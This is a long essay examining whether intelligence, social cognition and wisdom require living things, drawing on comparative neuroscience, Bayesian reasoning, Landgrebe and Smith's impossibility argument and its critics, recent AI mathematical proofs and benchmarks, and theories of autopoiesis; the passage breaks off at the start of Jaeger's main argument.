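Large language models are an imperfect test of whether intelligence can arise independently of living things. Wolfram (2018), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, observes that we recognize life on Earth by features such as RNA and cell membranes, which all known life shares because of its common history. He thinks our idea of intelligence is similarly tied to history. Language models share that history, since they learned from text that people wrote. If one turned out to have social cognition, that would refute the claim that only living tissue can exercise the capacity. It would not refute the claim that the capacity must originate with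 living things, but that claim gives a sceptic little support, since aeroplanes can fly even though they too originated with living things.

### Flight before aeroplanes

In 1800, a sceptic about flying machines had at least as good a record to point to as a sceptic about machine intelligence does. Balloons floated, but only animals had managed sustained, powered flight in bodies heavier than air. Birds, bats and insects had evolved it separately, and all of them flapped their wings. The first people who tried to build flying machines studied these animals. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2017) attributes their eventual success to learning the laws of aerodynamics from nature and then embodying them differently. The Wright brothers' flight in 1903 showed that flying requires lift and thrust, and that a living body is only one way to produce them.

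This refutes the general rule that anything we have seen only in living things requires life. But the parallel is weak in several ways as a guide to minds.

We can tell that a machine is flying because it stays up, but we can't tell from a machine's tactful words alone whether it understands the person it is talking to. Engineers could also learn from kites and gliders, which were non-living things already held up by moving air, and they had at least part of a theory of what a wing must do. We have no comparable theory of what a system needs in order to be wise. Flight is also chosen as the example because we know that machines achieved it. Other capacities seen only in living things in 1800, such as growing from an egg, are still seen only in living things.

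The aeroplane also does only part of what a bird does. It can carry three hundred passengers across an ocean but can't land on a twig, and Arsiwalla and colleagues note that engineers building soft robots still study how animals fly. Machines' social cognition could be similarly uneven, far beyond people's in some respects but lacking abilities that even a sparrow has.

### How many cases biology supplies

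Biologists once inferred that intelligence needs a particular brain structure because they had seen it only in animals with that structure, and they were wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts that for the first half of the twentieth century, neuroanatomists assumed that birds weren't very clever. In mammals, reasoning depends on the neocortex, the brain's six-layered outer sheet of neurons. Birds have nothing that looks like one, so anatomists attributed much of their behaviour to reflex. But ravens plan ahead, crows use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does pretty much what a chimpanzee does with 400 grams.

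Birds and mammals give us two separate cases of intelligence only if they developed it independently rather than inheriting it from a common ancestor. Their last common ancestor was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago, and no trace of its brain remains. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found circuits in birds that resembled those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later studied embryos and concluded the opposite, because the bird and mammal structures grow from different areas of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. For decades researchers on each side kept to their own methods.

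In February 2025, *Science* published studies that combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tracked when and where neurons form in developing chickens, geckos and mice. The adult circuits were much alike, but the animals built them at different times, in a different order and from different parts of the embryonic brain. That is hard to explain if all three inherited the finished design. Bastienne Zaremba's team, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types across chickens, mice and reptiles. Outside the hippocampal regions, the neurons that excite other neurons had diverged, while most types of inhibitory neuron were the same. Zaremba summarized the work as showing that the same circuits can be built from different kinds of cell.

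So the independence is partial. A third study, by Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck, found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that influences how these regions develop. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* likewise stresses that vertebrates with very different brain layouts have kept many of the same cell populations. The layouts are also less different than they once looked. *Conscious birds* describes cortex-like layers and columns in the sensory areas of bird brains. Experts disagree about whose view the findings support. Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's view.

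These studies also address the present question only indirectly. The researchers compared how brains develop, mostly in circuits that handle sensory information, and chickens and mice are not the animals that led people to rethink intelligence. For behavioural evidence, *Time in mind* reports that crows and their relatives match great apes in several areas, including planning and complex social cognition.

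Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, split from the vertebrate line more than 550 million years ago. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, which vertebrates rely on to remember events, but they can still remember the circumstances in which they learned something. *Time in mind* describes experiments in which the same cue led to different outcomes in different contexts. After a delay, the cuttlefish faced identical cues and could choose correctly only by recalling where and under what conditions they had learned each rule.

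The number of cases depends on the capacity. For learning and memory, biology offers at least three fairly independent ones. For social cognition it offers closer to two, because cephalopods are poor evidence for it. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* describes them as relatively non-social. Dolphins and whales might count as half a case more. According to *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, their neocortex expanded very differently from that of primates and produced strikingly similar abilities, but they count only in part because both groups began with a mammal's brain. General wisdom has only one well-documented case, humans. A sceptic who takes this record at face value should conclude that wisdom requires being human, which hardly anyone wants to defend.

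The separate origins of intelligence show that it doesn't depend on one particular brain design. They also support the functionalist idea that the arrangement of a circuit can matter more than the type of cell in it. But all of these animals are alive and use neurons. *The Cosmic Zoo* calls a nervous system an apparent prerequisite for intelligence, while emphasizing how often intelligence evolved once nervous systems existed. By studying more species, we would learn more about which designs work, but not whether intelligence can exist without life, because all of them are alive.

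### Ant colonies and companies

Groups of organisms are a borderline case. An ant colony finds food, builds bridges and runs a nest with millions of inhabitants, though no single ant could plan any of this. Desmond and Haslam note that people have argued that true intelligence arises at the level of the nest, the shoal or the nation-state. In their classification of possible conscious systems, Arsiwalla and colleagues put groups in a separate category from organisms and machines.

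An ant colony has no body in the usual sense, and its signals are chemicals that ants leave on the ground. If it solves problems, then some problem-solving doesn't need continuous living tissue. But the colony is still made of organisms, so it counts as a biological system here. It is also unclear how much of the problem-solving the colony itself does. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute nest-building to the evolution of the species, as they do a pigeon's homing instinct, and reserve "collective intelligence" for cooperation that achieves more than individuals could.

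Human organizations are the most impressive example of the latter. Pothos and Widdows borrow the phrase "community of knowledge" to describe how even simple parts of our lives depend on what huge numbers of other people know, and they credit written language for much of this. A good deal of what a civilization knows is therefore already stored in non-living things, such as paper and ink, but people still have to read it and act on it. When a company handles a delicate negotiation well, its tact may come entirely from the negotiators.

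A company could replace its staff with software, one job at a time. Anyone who calls the original firm a biological system and denies that an artificial system could do its work has to say which replacement would leave the firm unable to do it. Whichever replacement they chose, the evidence would come from how the firm then performed, and the label "biological" would not help anyone predict that.

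### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much each kind of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. The rule multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that biology is necessary for social cognition. In thousands of years of observation before computers, nobody found a non-living case, but this raises the probability by only half a percentage point. If biology is necessary, the probability of finding no such case is 1. If it isn't, the probability is still very high, say 0.98, because hardly anything existed that could have been one. The new figure is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98), or 50.5%.

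If social cognition requires biology, a machine will probably fail a demanding test of it, though it might pass by luck or trickery. The machine may also fail if biology isn't necessary, because its builders may not have found a design that works.

| Evidence | Probability if biology is necessary | Probability if it is not | Resulting probability that it is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No non-living case before computers | 1 | 0.98 | 50.5% |
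| Then a machine fails the test | 0.9 | 0.4 | about 70% |
| Or it passes | 0.1 | 0.6 | about 15% |
| Or it passes a test that mere mimicry would pass half the time | 0.5 | 0.6 | about 46% |

One pass or failure on a good test does far more than the entire earlier record. A pass on a test that mimicry can beat does very little. (Strictly, the 0.6 in the last row should rise as well, since a machine could also bluff its way through in a world where biology isn't necessary. If machines that have the capacity always pass, the right figure is 0.78 and the result is about 40%.)

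Starting points matter too. Someone who begins at 90% will drop to about 60% after a pass on the good test, but only to about 88% after a pass on the poor one. If ten similar models fail for the same reason, their results are closer to one observation than to ten, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds ten times.

Most of the disagreement is about the 0.1, the chance that a machine could pass the test without having the capacity. That chance depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A test that works for people can fail for a machine if, for instance, the answers were in its training data. Two people who accept every result on theory of mind in language models can still reach very different conclusions because they assign different values to that chance.

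### Skills once reserved for humans

The record of other "only humans can" claims serves as evidence here, as other lecture audiences do in Goodman's example. Research on animals overturned the first of these claims. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) lists complex problem-solving, making and using tools, and complex social understanding among the abilities once thought uniquely human, until researchers reported them in other primates.

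Some claims about what machines couldn't do were about more than performance. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied with an imaginary oral exam in which the examiner asks a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as an easy contrivance. Language models can now keep it up for as long as the examiner likes, which refutes the claim that machines can't write sonnets but doesn't settle whether a machine could write one because of something it felt.

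Claims that machines can't perform a particular task have a poor record. A computer beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that startled experts. Each time, many people decided that the skill hadn't required intelligence after all. Desmond and Haslam quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler on this habit: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." They argue that this happens because we call a solution intelligent when it exceeds what we expected, and stop once we can predict it.

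That may be true of observers, but as Chollet argued, they were often right to revise their views. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes early programs that solved puzzles and played games but were largely useless for messier problems. The record is also biased, because a prediction that machines will never do something makes a good story only once it has failed. And the skills machines acquired first tended to have a clear criterion of success, such as checkmate in chess.

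Mathematical discovery was one of the strongest remaining candidates for a capacity found only in living things. Turing discussed the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new, but his answer was rather thin. He said that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. A much better answer is now available. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that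 the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model, Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

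Bostrom's list includes scientific creativity, along with general wisdom and social skills. At least in mathematics, it is no longer true that only living things have shown such creativity. The models learned their mathematics from people, but so did every mathematician, and Turing had already asked who could be sure that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". A fairer reservation is that science also involves choosing questions and designing experiments, which a proof of a famous conjecture doesn't test.

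For social cognition and wisdom, the proofs are indirect evidence. They weaken the general argument that a capacity seen only in living things probably needs life, because a very prominent example turned out not to need it. How far this carries over depends on whether abilities occur together, as they roughly do in people. Desmond and Haslam point out that skilled tool use is a good sign of theory of mind in humans because children develop the two together, but that it would be a mistake to assume the same of a sea otter. Crows, cuttlefish and chess programs all fit badly into the common picture, described in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, in which all minds can be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. If that picture were right, a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would surely be able to tell when a colleague is only being polite.

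Mathematics also has an advantage over the other two capacities because a computer can check every line of a proof. Developers can therefore train a model on problems where they can be certain whether it succeeded, and nobody has to wonder whether the result is only a good imitation. Advice on a failing marriage can't be checked this way, since a couple who follow it may still disagree years later about whether it was wise.

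## The argument that complex systems cannot be engineered

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that mathematics rules out machines that understand people well enough to give advice on a marriage. If they are right, nobody will ever need to work out how to check such advice. The second edition of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument of the first and gives separate chapters to their case that machines will master neither language nor social interaction.

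In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can build a machine with even the intelligence of a bee.

### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith divide systems into logic systems and complex systems. People can predict the behaviour of a logic system, such as a toaster or the solar system, from the laws of physics and logic. Landgrebe and Smith put everything that engineers build in this group, including neural networks. Complex systems include all living things, the weather and the stock market. The 2021 paper contrasts the two kinds on three properties.

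A logic system has a fixed phase space, which is the set of all the states it could be in, with one dimension for each quantity that describes it. A pendulum has two, its angle and its speed, and will never acquire a third. A child who learns to swim or play tag starts doing things that no earlier list of quantities covered, so the child's phase space changes.

A logic system is also ergodic, which means that over a long time each of its parts spends time in every region of the phase space in proportion to the region's size. For example, a molecule of gas in a sealed box spends about half its time in the left half of the box. This regularity lets physicists predict how the gas will respond to heating without following individual molecules. Children in a playground also form patterns, but they can abandon them at any moment for countless reasons, so watching them for longer doesn't reveal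 a law.

The third property is independence from context. A car works anywhere with gravity, oxygen and fairly even ground that isn't too steep. People behave differently in different surroundings. Someone who jokes at a party may hardly speak at a funeral the next morning.

Ergodicity doesn't separate logic systems from complex systems as neatly as this suggests. The Earth could have the same energy on a long, thin orbit or a steeply tilted one, but it follows nearly the same path every year. So the solar system, which Landgrebe and Smith class as a logic system, isn't ergodic, yet astronomers predict it extremely well.

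Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems in their book and again in their 2024 reply to critics. Their *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence* (2022) illustrates most of these properties with examples from everyday life, and the table below draws on those examples.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | New parts and new kinds of interaction can appear at any time | Somebody coins a word |
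| Element-dependent interactions | Different parts interact in different ways, so the behaviour is irregular and hard to repeat | The stock market |
| Force overlay | Several forces act at once and may affect one another | A host offers a chocolate éclair to a guest who wants to lose weight |
| Non-ergodic phase space | The system doesn't spread its time evenly over its possible states | Children in a playground |
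| Drivenness | A source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | An animal that lives on plants |
| Context-dependence | The behaviour changes with the surroundings | The guest at the party and the funeral |
| Chaos | Differences too small to measure lead to very different results | A brain, whose neurons nobody can measure finely enough |

They say that any one of these properties makes a system complex, and that logic systems have none of them. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that engineers build only logic systems. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is chaotic, and a hobbyist can make one. The hobbyist can't predict where it will be a few minutes after release, but doesn't need to, because the aim was only to make something that swings unpredictably.

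### From complexity to impossibility

The argument itself is short:

1. Human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain together with the rest of the body.
2. To engineer something with that intelligence, people need a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

The argument depends largely on how good the model in step 2 has to be. Landgrebe and Smith want it to be "synoptic", meaning that engineers can use it to build or emulate the system, and "adequate", meaning that it meets the requirements they have set.

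Landgrebe and Smith support step 3 by going through the kinds of mathematical model. A deterministic model, such as Newton's equations for a planet, uses a fixed set of variables. When a complex system develops new variables, the model stops fitting it, sometimes suddenly, and the errors grow with time, as they do in a weather forecast. A statistical model needs samples from a stable distribution. Pollsters can rely on a thousand voters because those voters resemble the rest, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic process has no stable distribution, so no sample of its past represents its future. They add that even for a honeybee learning to associate two signals, scientists can't build an exact model that holds across laboratories with the same set-up.

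The 2021 paper applies this to an agent's surroundings more than to its brain. A self-driving car in San Francisco may meet a low flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. Other drivers, pedestrians and the weather are complex systems, so they keep producing combinations that the training data didn't contain.

A system with a fixed set of variables can still represent new things, which weakens the point about new variables. English gains words every year, but people spell them with the same 26 letters. A language model likewise has a fixed set of tokens, and it can use them to read and write newly coined words. A fixed phase space can also be enormous. With 100,000 different tokens there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible texts of a thousand tokens, which leaves plenty of room for new conversations. This doesn't show that a trained model will handle new cases well, which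 only testing can determine.

### A ladder to the moon

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that engineers don't need a perfect copy of a brain. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its internal steps, from simulating it, which only means getting the same results. Most AI researchers want the results. Human abilities also vary, so a machine would only have to perform within the human range, which includes misunderstanding puns and responding badly in emergencies. Every useful model leaves things out, just as the pilot of a hot-air balloon doesn't track the molecules of the air and would fly worse if they tried to.

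Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument doesn't involve perfection. They say that mathematicians can't model any complex system well enough, and give the example of a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error.

They have a point about the word, since their own term is "adequate". But adequacy depends on the requirements, and an inexact model might be adequate if it only has to deal with people about as well as people do. Their book sets a much higher standard. Rapaport quotes them as holding that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and as wanting self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof, which no human driver has. Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

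Rapaport also denies that Landgrebe and Smith have proved anything impossible. They say they mean mathematical impossibility, and compare it to the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. According to Rapaport, they show that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems and then conclude that nobody ever could. To support that conclusion, they cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics would not come. Rapaport compares their reasoning to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is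 long enough.

He is right about this, and Landgrebe and Smith partly concede it in their 2021 paper. They limit the claim to "the mathematics which exists today" and allow that suitable methods might appear if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. In 2024 they gave a further reason to expect no such change: human mathematical ability has limits that are almost certainly biological, and it can capture only regularities. That might limit human mathematicians, but it is an awkward reason to call machine intelligence impossible, because it wouldn't apply to a machine that does mathematics, and the 2026 proofs suggest that such machines exist.

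### Umbrellas and drum machines

Landgrebe and Smith also have a quick argument for step 3. They say that anything that runs on a computer is a process in a logic system, so it can only be a model of a logic system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) replies in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that this confuses two senses of "model". A scale model of a ship shares some of the ship's physical properties, but a mathematical model describes a thing and needn't resemble it.

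He gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. Under these rules, some patterns move across the grid, some make copies of other patterns, and some grow without end. The rules are simple, but usually the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it.

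Landgrebe and Smith answered that such a program imitates part of what a complex system produces without becoming a complex system, and that the same is true of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. That may be true, but it is a different claim from step 3, which was about whether a complex system can be modelled. Their new objection matters only if a thing has to be a complex system to be intelligent, and they haven't shown that it does.

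Simon also questions how well people deal with complex systems. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given street at a given hour a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and everyone sometimes alienates a friend by accident. People don't cope with the world if coping means doing as well as someone who had complete models of it. If muddling through with rules of thumb counts as coping, a computer wouldn't need complete models either, since many of those rules are easy to compute.

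Landgrebe and Smith replied that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but that it is his and not theirs. They also called its first premise false, which must be a slip, because the premise is that some complex systems cannot be adequately modeled, which they themselves hold. Their denial that the argument is theirs is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which argues that an agent must deal with complex surroundings, that nobody can model these surroundings, and that nobody can therefore build the agent. Simon's objection seems to defeat this version of the argument.

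The version about the brain survives it, and here Simon distinguishes a copy of one particular thing from a new example of its kind. Forecasters can't say long in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves the way hurricanes generally do. It may likewise be impossible to build a program that makes every choice you would make, but someone could still build a program with human-level intelligence and choices of its own. The SP-1200, a drum machine from the 1980s, rounds off the timing of its beats and so can't reproduce a human drummer's tiny irregularities. Hip-hop producers still made music with it, so a sceptic would have to show that those irregularities are essential to music.

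Landgrebe and Smith's reply doesn't address this distinction, which is Simon's most damaging point. As Simon says, the distinction doesn't establish that a computer can be intelligent, but it does mean that the unpredictability of individual brains is no obstacle.

### Building without a predictive model

Step 2 is plausible for bridges, because engineers calculate the loads before construction, but developers didn't make large language models this way. They chose a layout for the network, a body of text and a penalty for bad predictions, and the training software found the weights. None of them wrote down a model of conversation, let alone of the brain, or could have predicted the finished network's abilities from its design.

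Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this. They argue that a trained network is an algorithm because it runs on a computer, and that an algorithm is a piece of mathematics. On their view, the builders of GPT-3, the language model they had in mind, therefore have a mathematical model of it, though a very long one with 175 billion parameters, or weights.

But this changes what step 2 requires. Having a model of a network could mean having its formula, which anyone with enough computers can run, or it could mean being able to tell beforehand what the network will do, which nobody can do for 175 billion weights. Landgrebe and Smith make this last point when they explain why attempts to make such systems explicable so often fail. If the formula is enough, developers can meet the requirement by training a network, without understanding brains or conversation. If step 2 requires prediction, language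 models show that people can engineer very capable systems without it. Landgrebe and Smith deny that language models are intelligent, but step 2 relies on a general claim about engineering, and that claim is false if it covers everything engineers build.

Some of their own remarks also support this. Landgrebe has compared designing neural networks to alchemy, because developers try out different data and layouts until something works. In a 2024 reply, he and his co-author wrote that engineers need some way of testing a machine, but that it needn't be mathematical, and gave the braking of car tyres as an example. This standard is sensible and no longer requires a predictive model, and developers already judge language models by it. Elsewhere in the reply, though, they repeat that engineering is possible only with a predictive model.

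A defender of step 2 could make the narrower claim that training works for some tasks but can't produce intelligence because no training data could be good enough. The argument would then depend on how well networks handle cases unlike those they learned from, which can't be determined from thermodynamics or the definition of a machine.

### What evolution did without a plan

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gave two arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, the emulation argument, has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and an emulation of it would be an AI. He added the condition "absent defeaters", since a disaster could stop the research or people could decide not to go ahead.

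Landgrebe and Smith's case about the brain challenges the second premise. If they are right, nobody will ever emulate a particular brain exactly. But by Simon's distinction, Chalmers needs only a working example of a human-like brain, not a perfect copy of anyone's. Even that may be unachievable in practice, because it would take very detailed measurements of living tissue and perhaps, as Cao's work on neurons suggests, much more than a map of their connections. Chalmers's argument shows how AI might be possible in principle, but it is weak evidence about when anyone will build it.

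Chalmers's evolution argument is shorter. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can do it before long.

Landgrebe and Smith accept the first premise and reject the second. They say that evolution had no plan and worked through an immense series of mostly chance events and every organism's drive to survive and reproduce. Nobody knows how to engineer that drive, or how to reproduce evolutionary pressures outside very artificial conditions, such as a Petri dish. They add that anyone who could emulate evolution wouldn't need to, because evolution is more complex than intelligence, so emulating intelligence directly would be easier.

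They are right that the second premise doesn't follow from the first. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and it may also have been extraordinarily lucky. However rarely evolution leads to intelligence, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did, so its success here reveals little about the odds.

But a more modest version of the argument still challenges their position. Evolution made brains without a mathematical model of anything, so a process can produce intelligence without one. Landgrebe and Smith even grant that people can create intelligence without mathematics, by having children. They still have to show that no process people set up with non-living parts could do it. Training a neural network is one such process. It resembles evolution only loosely, because the software calculates each adjustment from the errors instead of relying on chance variation,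 but in both cases nobody has to understand the result beforehand. Some people think that a mind needs the drive to survive because it needs autopoiesis, a living system's continual production of its own parts and boundary. That claim is about life and doesn't depend on what mathematicians can model.

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?* (2024), suggest that machines might evolve. They agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody can deliberately engineer a complete emulation of a brain, and that programs on digital computers only approximate human intelligence. But they imagine a civilization of inorganic beings whose engineers learned to build simple cells that copied themselves. In this story, some of the cells drifted to Earth in frozen matter and evolved into humans. Humans would then descend from engineered products, which would make them "evolutionary machines" by Schulz and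 Hastings's definition. Schulz and Hastings consider the story very improbable, but they need it only to be possible because they are arguing against the claim that machine intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith called this thought experiment science fiction and replied that a machine always remains a machine, because engineers build it from a model with a constant phase space. That doesn't answer the thought experiment. If a self-copying machine had descendants that changed in unplanned ways, either they would still be machines, in which case machines can evolve, or they would by definition no longer be machines. In the second case, "no machine will be intelligent" is true by definition, as it is under Scheler's definition, and this leaves open what people could set in motion with metal and silicon. Schulz and Hastings, however, offer no reason to think that anyone is close to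 making such a machine.

### The predictions of 2021 and 2024

The argument can also be judged by its predictions. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machine learning can't teach machines to hold real conversations. They reasoned that recorded conversations come from complex systems, so a model trained on them fits unrepresentative data. It would fail in the next conversation or in one soon afterwards, and unlike a person's failures, this would show that it couldn't meet basic human expectations at all. They remarked that after more than fifty years chatbots still couldn't book a room or a flight smoothly, and called an agent that could respond spontaneously for long, as people do, "unreachable". They also held that models like GPT-3 don't generalise beyond their training data and would always remain narrow.

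ChatGPT appeared about a year later. Language models trained on recorded text now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and most users find that they meet basic expectations. The prediction was wrong, which is also a failure for the theory, because Landgrebe and Smith derived the prediction directly from the claim that conversation has no distribution to learn from.

They don't accept this. In 2024 they wrote that nothing had changed and that chatbots react to what users type without taking part in a conversation. In their view, a chatbot can't sustain a conversation that meets anyone's "psychologically demanding needs". This standard is much higher than basic expectations, and it may be reasonable for social cognition. But a system could fail to meet it for many reasons, and failure wouldn't confirm what they said in 2021.

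They also gave a new argument, that nobody could collect the training data for conversation because after a few exchanges a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy. By the same reasoning, children couldn't learn to add, because there are about 10<sup>40</sup> pairs of twenty-digit numbers. Yet a child who has practised on a few hundred sums can add any of them. Learning works when a few cases reveal a pattern that the others share, and whether there is such a pattern doesn't depend on the number of possible cases.

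Another claim from 2024 is that ChatGPT "can respond only to prompts pertaining to the contents of its training material". If this means that the prompts must be on topics the training text covers, it is nearly true but hardly a limitation, since the text covers nearly every topic. If it means that the answers must already be in the text, it is false, because Claude and Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis when no training text contained one.

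Self-driving cars have also done better than Landgrebe and Smith expected. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in San Francisco in 2024. The cars rely on detailed maps and can get guidance from remote staff, so they aren't fully independent, but they carry passengers through the traffic that Landgrebe and Smith chose as their example. Their comparison with termites colonising a house supports their case better. It sets a standard taken from Brooks's goal of robots that maintain themselves in a changing environment, and current machines still do badly by that standard.

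### Easy questions that models get wrong

Landgrebe and Smith were closer to right about how machines fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. For one question, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. For another, it is shown a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

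The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family started from a newly written question that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. Reviewers also checked that the question was easy to explain and needed no special knowledge, and that a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 81% to 92%. Given four tries, these models found a right answer in every family, so they failed mostly because they used an ability unreliably rather than lacking it. Weaker models did far worse, and the lowest consistency score among the models shown was 19%.

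Some of the drop is expected by chance, because anyone who is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The sample also favours questions that models tend to get wrong. Still, the result matters to anyone who defines a capacity as something a system can do reliably, just as we expect a person who can count mugs to count them correctly from one day to the next.

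*Humanity's First Exam* is therefore good evidence that single scores make machines look more capable than they are, but weaker evidence for the theory that machines fail because they can't handle complex systems. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The mugs are in a still photograph where nothing changes, and the right answer is four. That task has very little in common with a playground full of children. If machines failed because of changing variables and missing distributions, these questions should have been among the ones they were least likely to get wrong. The exam can't show how models do in long conversations, because every item is a single question with a definite answer.

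Other research on vision has mixed results. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions about visual tasks that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about the positions of objects, sometimes after one had moved. People were right 87% of the time on questions such as which of two objects is closer, and 71% on questions that involve a particular distance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 86%. When a movement changed the correct answer, people were right only 68.5% of the time, mainly because they failed to update their picture of the scene. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

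## The argument that intelligence needs a living body

Sceptics who argue from biology point out that living things make and repair themselves. They argue that a system that doesn't do this has no goals of its own and nothing matters to it, so it can't be generally intelligent.

### How a cell makes itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis in the 1970s for this kind of self-production. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it with a single cell. The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins must fold into the right shapes to work, which requires the fluid inside the cell to have the right composition. The cell controls that composition by moving substances in and out through its membrane, and the membrane and its pumps are made of the fats and proteins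 that metabolism produced. If metabolism, folding or transport stops, the other two soon stop.

A car also takes in fuel, but it doesn't make its own pistons, and a mechanic has to replace them when they wear out. A candle flame keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build any parts that control the burning.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made the idea more exact by borrowing Aristotle's distinction between material and efficient causes. Flour is a material cause of bread, and the baker, who turns the flour into bread, is an efficient cause. In a cell, according to *A Matter of Time*, the material causes include nutrients and ions, and the efficient causes include enzymes and molecular motors. Rosen held that an organism is closed to efficient causation, meaning that it takes its materials from outside but makes all of its own efficient causes.

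His basic model has three functions:

- f, metabolism, turns materials A into products B.
- Φ, repair, uses the products to make new copies of f, because enzymes wear out.
- β, replication, uses f to make new copies of Φ.

Something must also make β, and this chain of makers could go on forever. Rosen proposed that one of the products in B can serve as β, roughly on condition that only one possible Φ would turn that product into f. Metabolism, f, makes the product, so f makes β, β makes Φ, and Φ makes f.

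Rosen concluded that no computer could fully simulate such a system. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart disputed this by expressing this kind of closure in the lambda calculus, a very simple programming language. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, but thinks it extremely unlikely that such a program would be alive or behave in all the ways an organism can.

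### Jaeger's case

Jaeger lists seven ingredients of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks that algorithms can manage only reasoning, problem solving and some learning. His main argument runs as follows:

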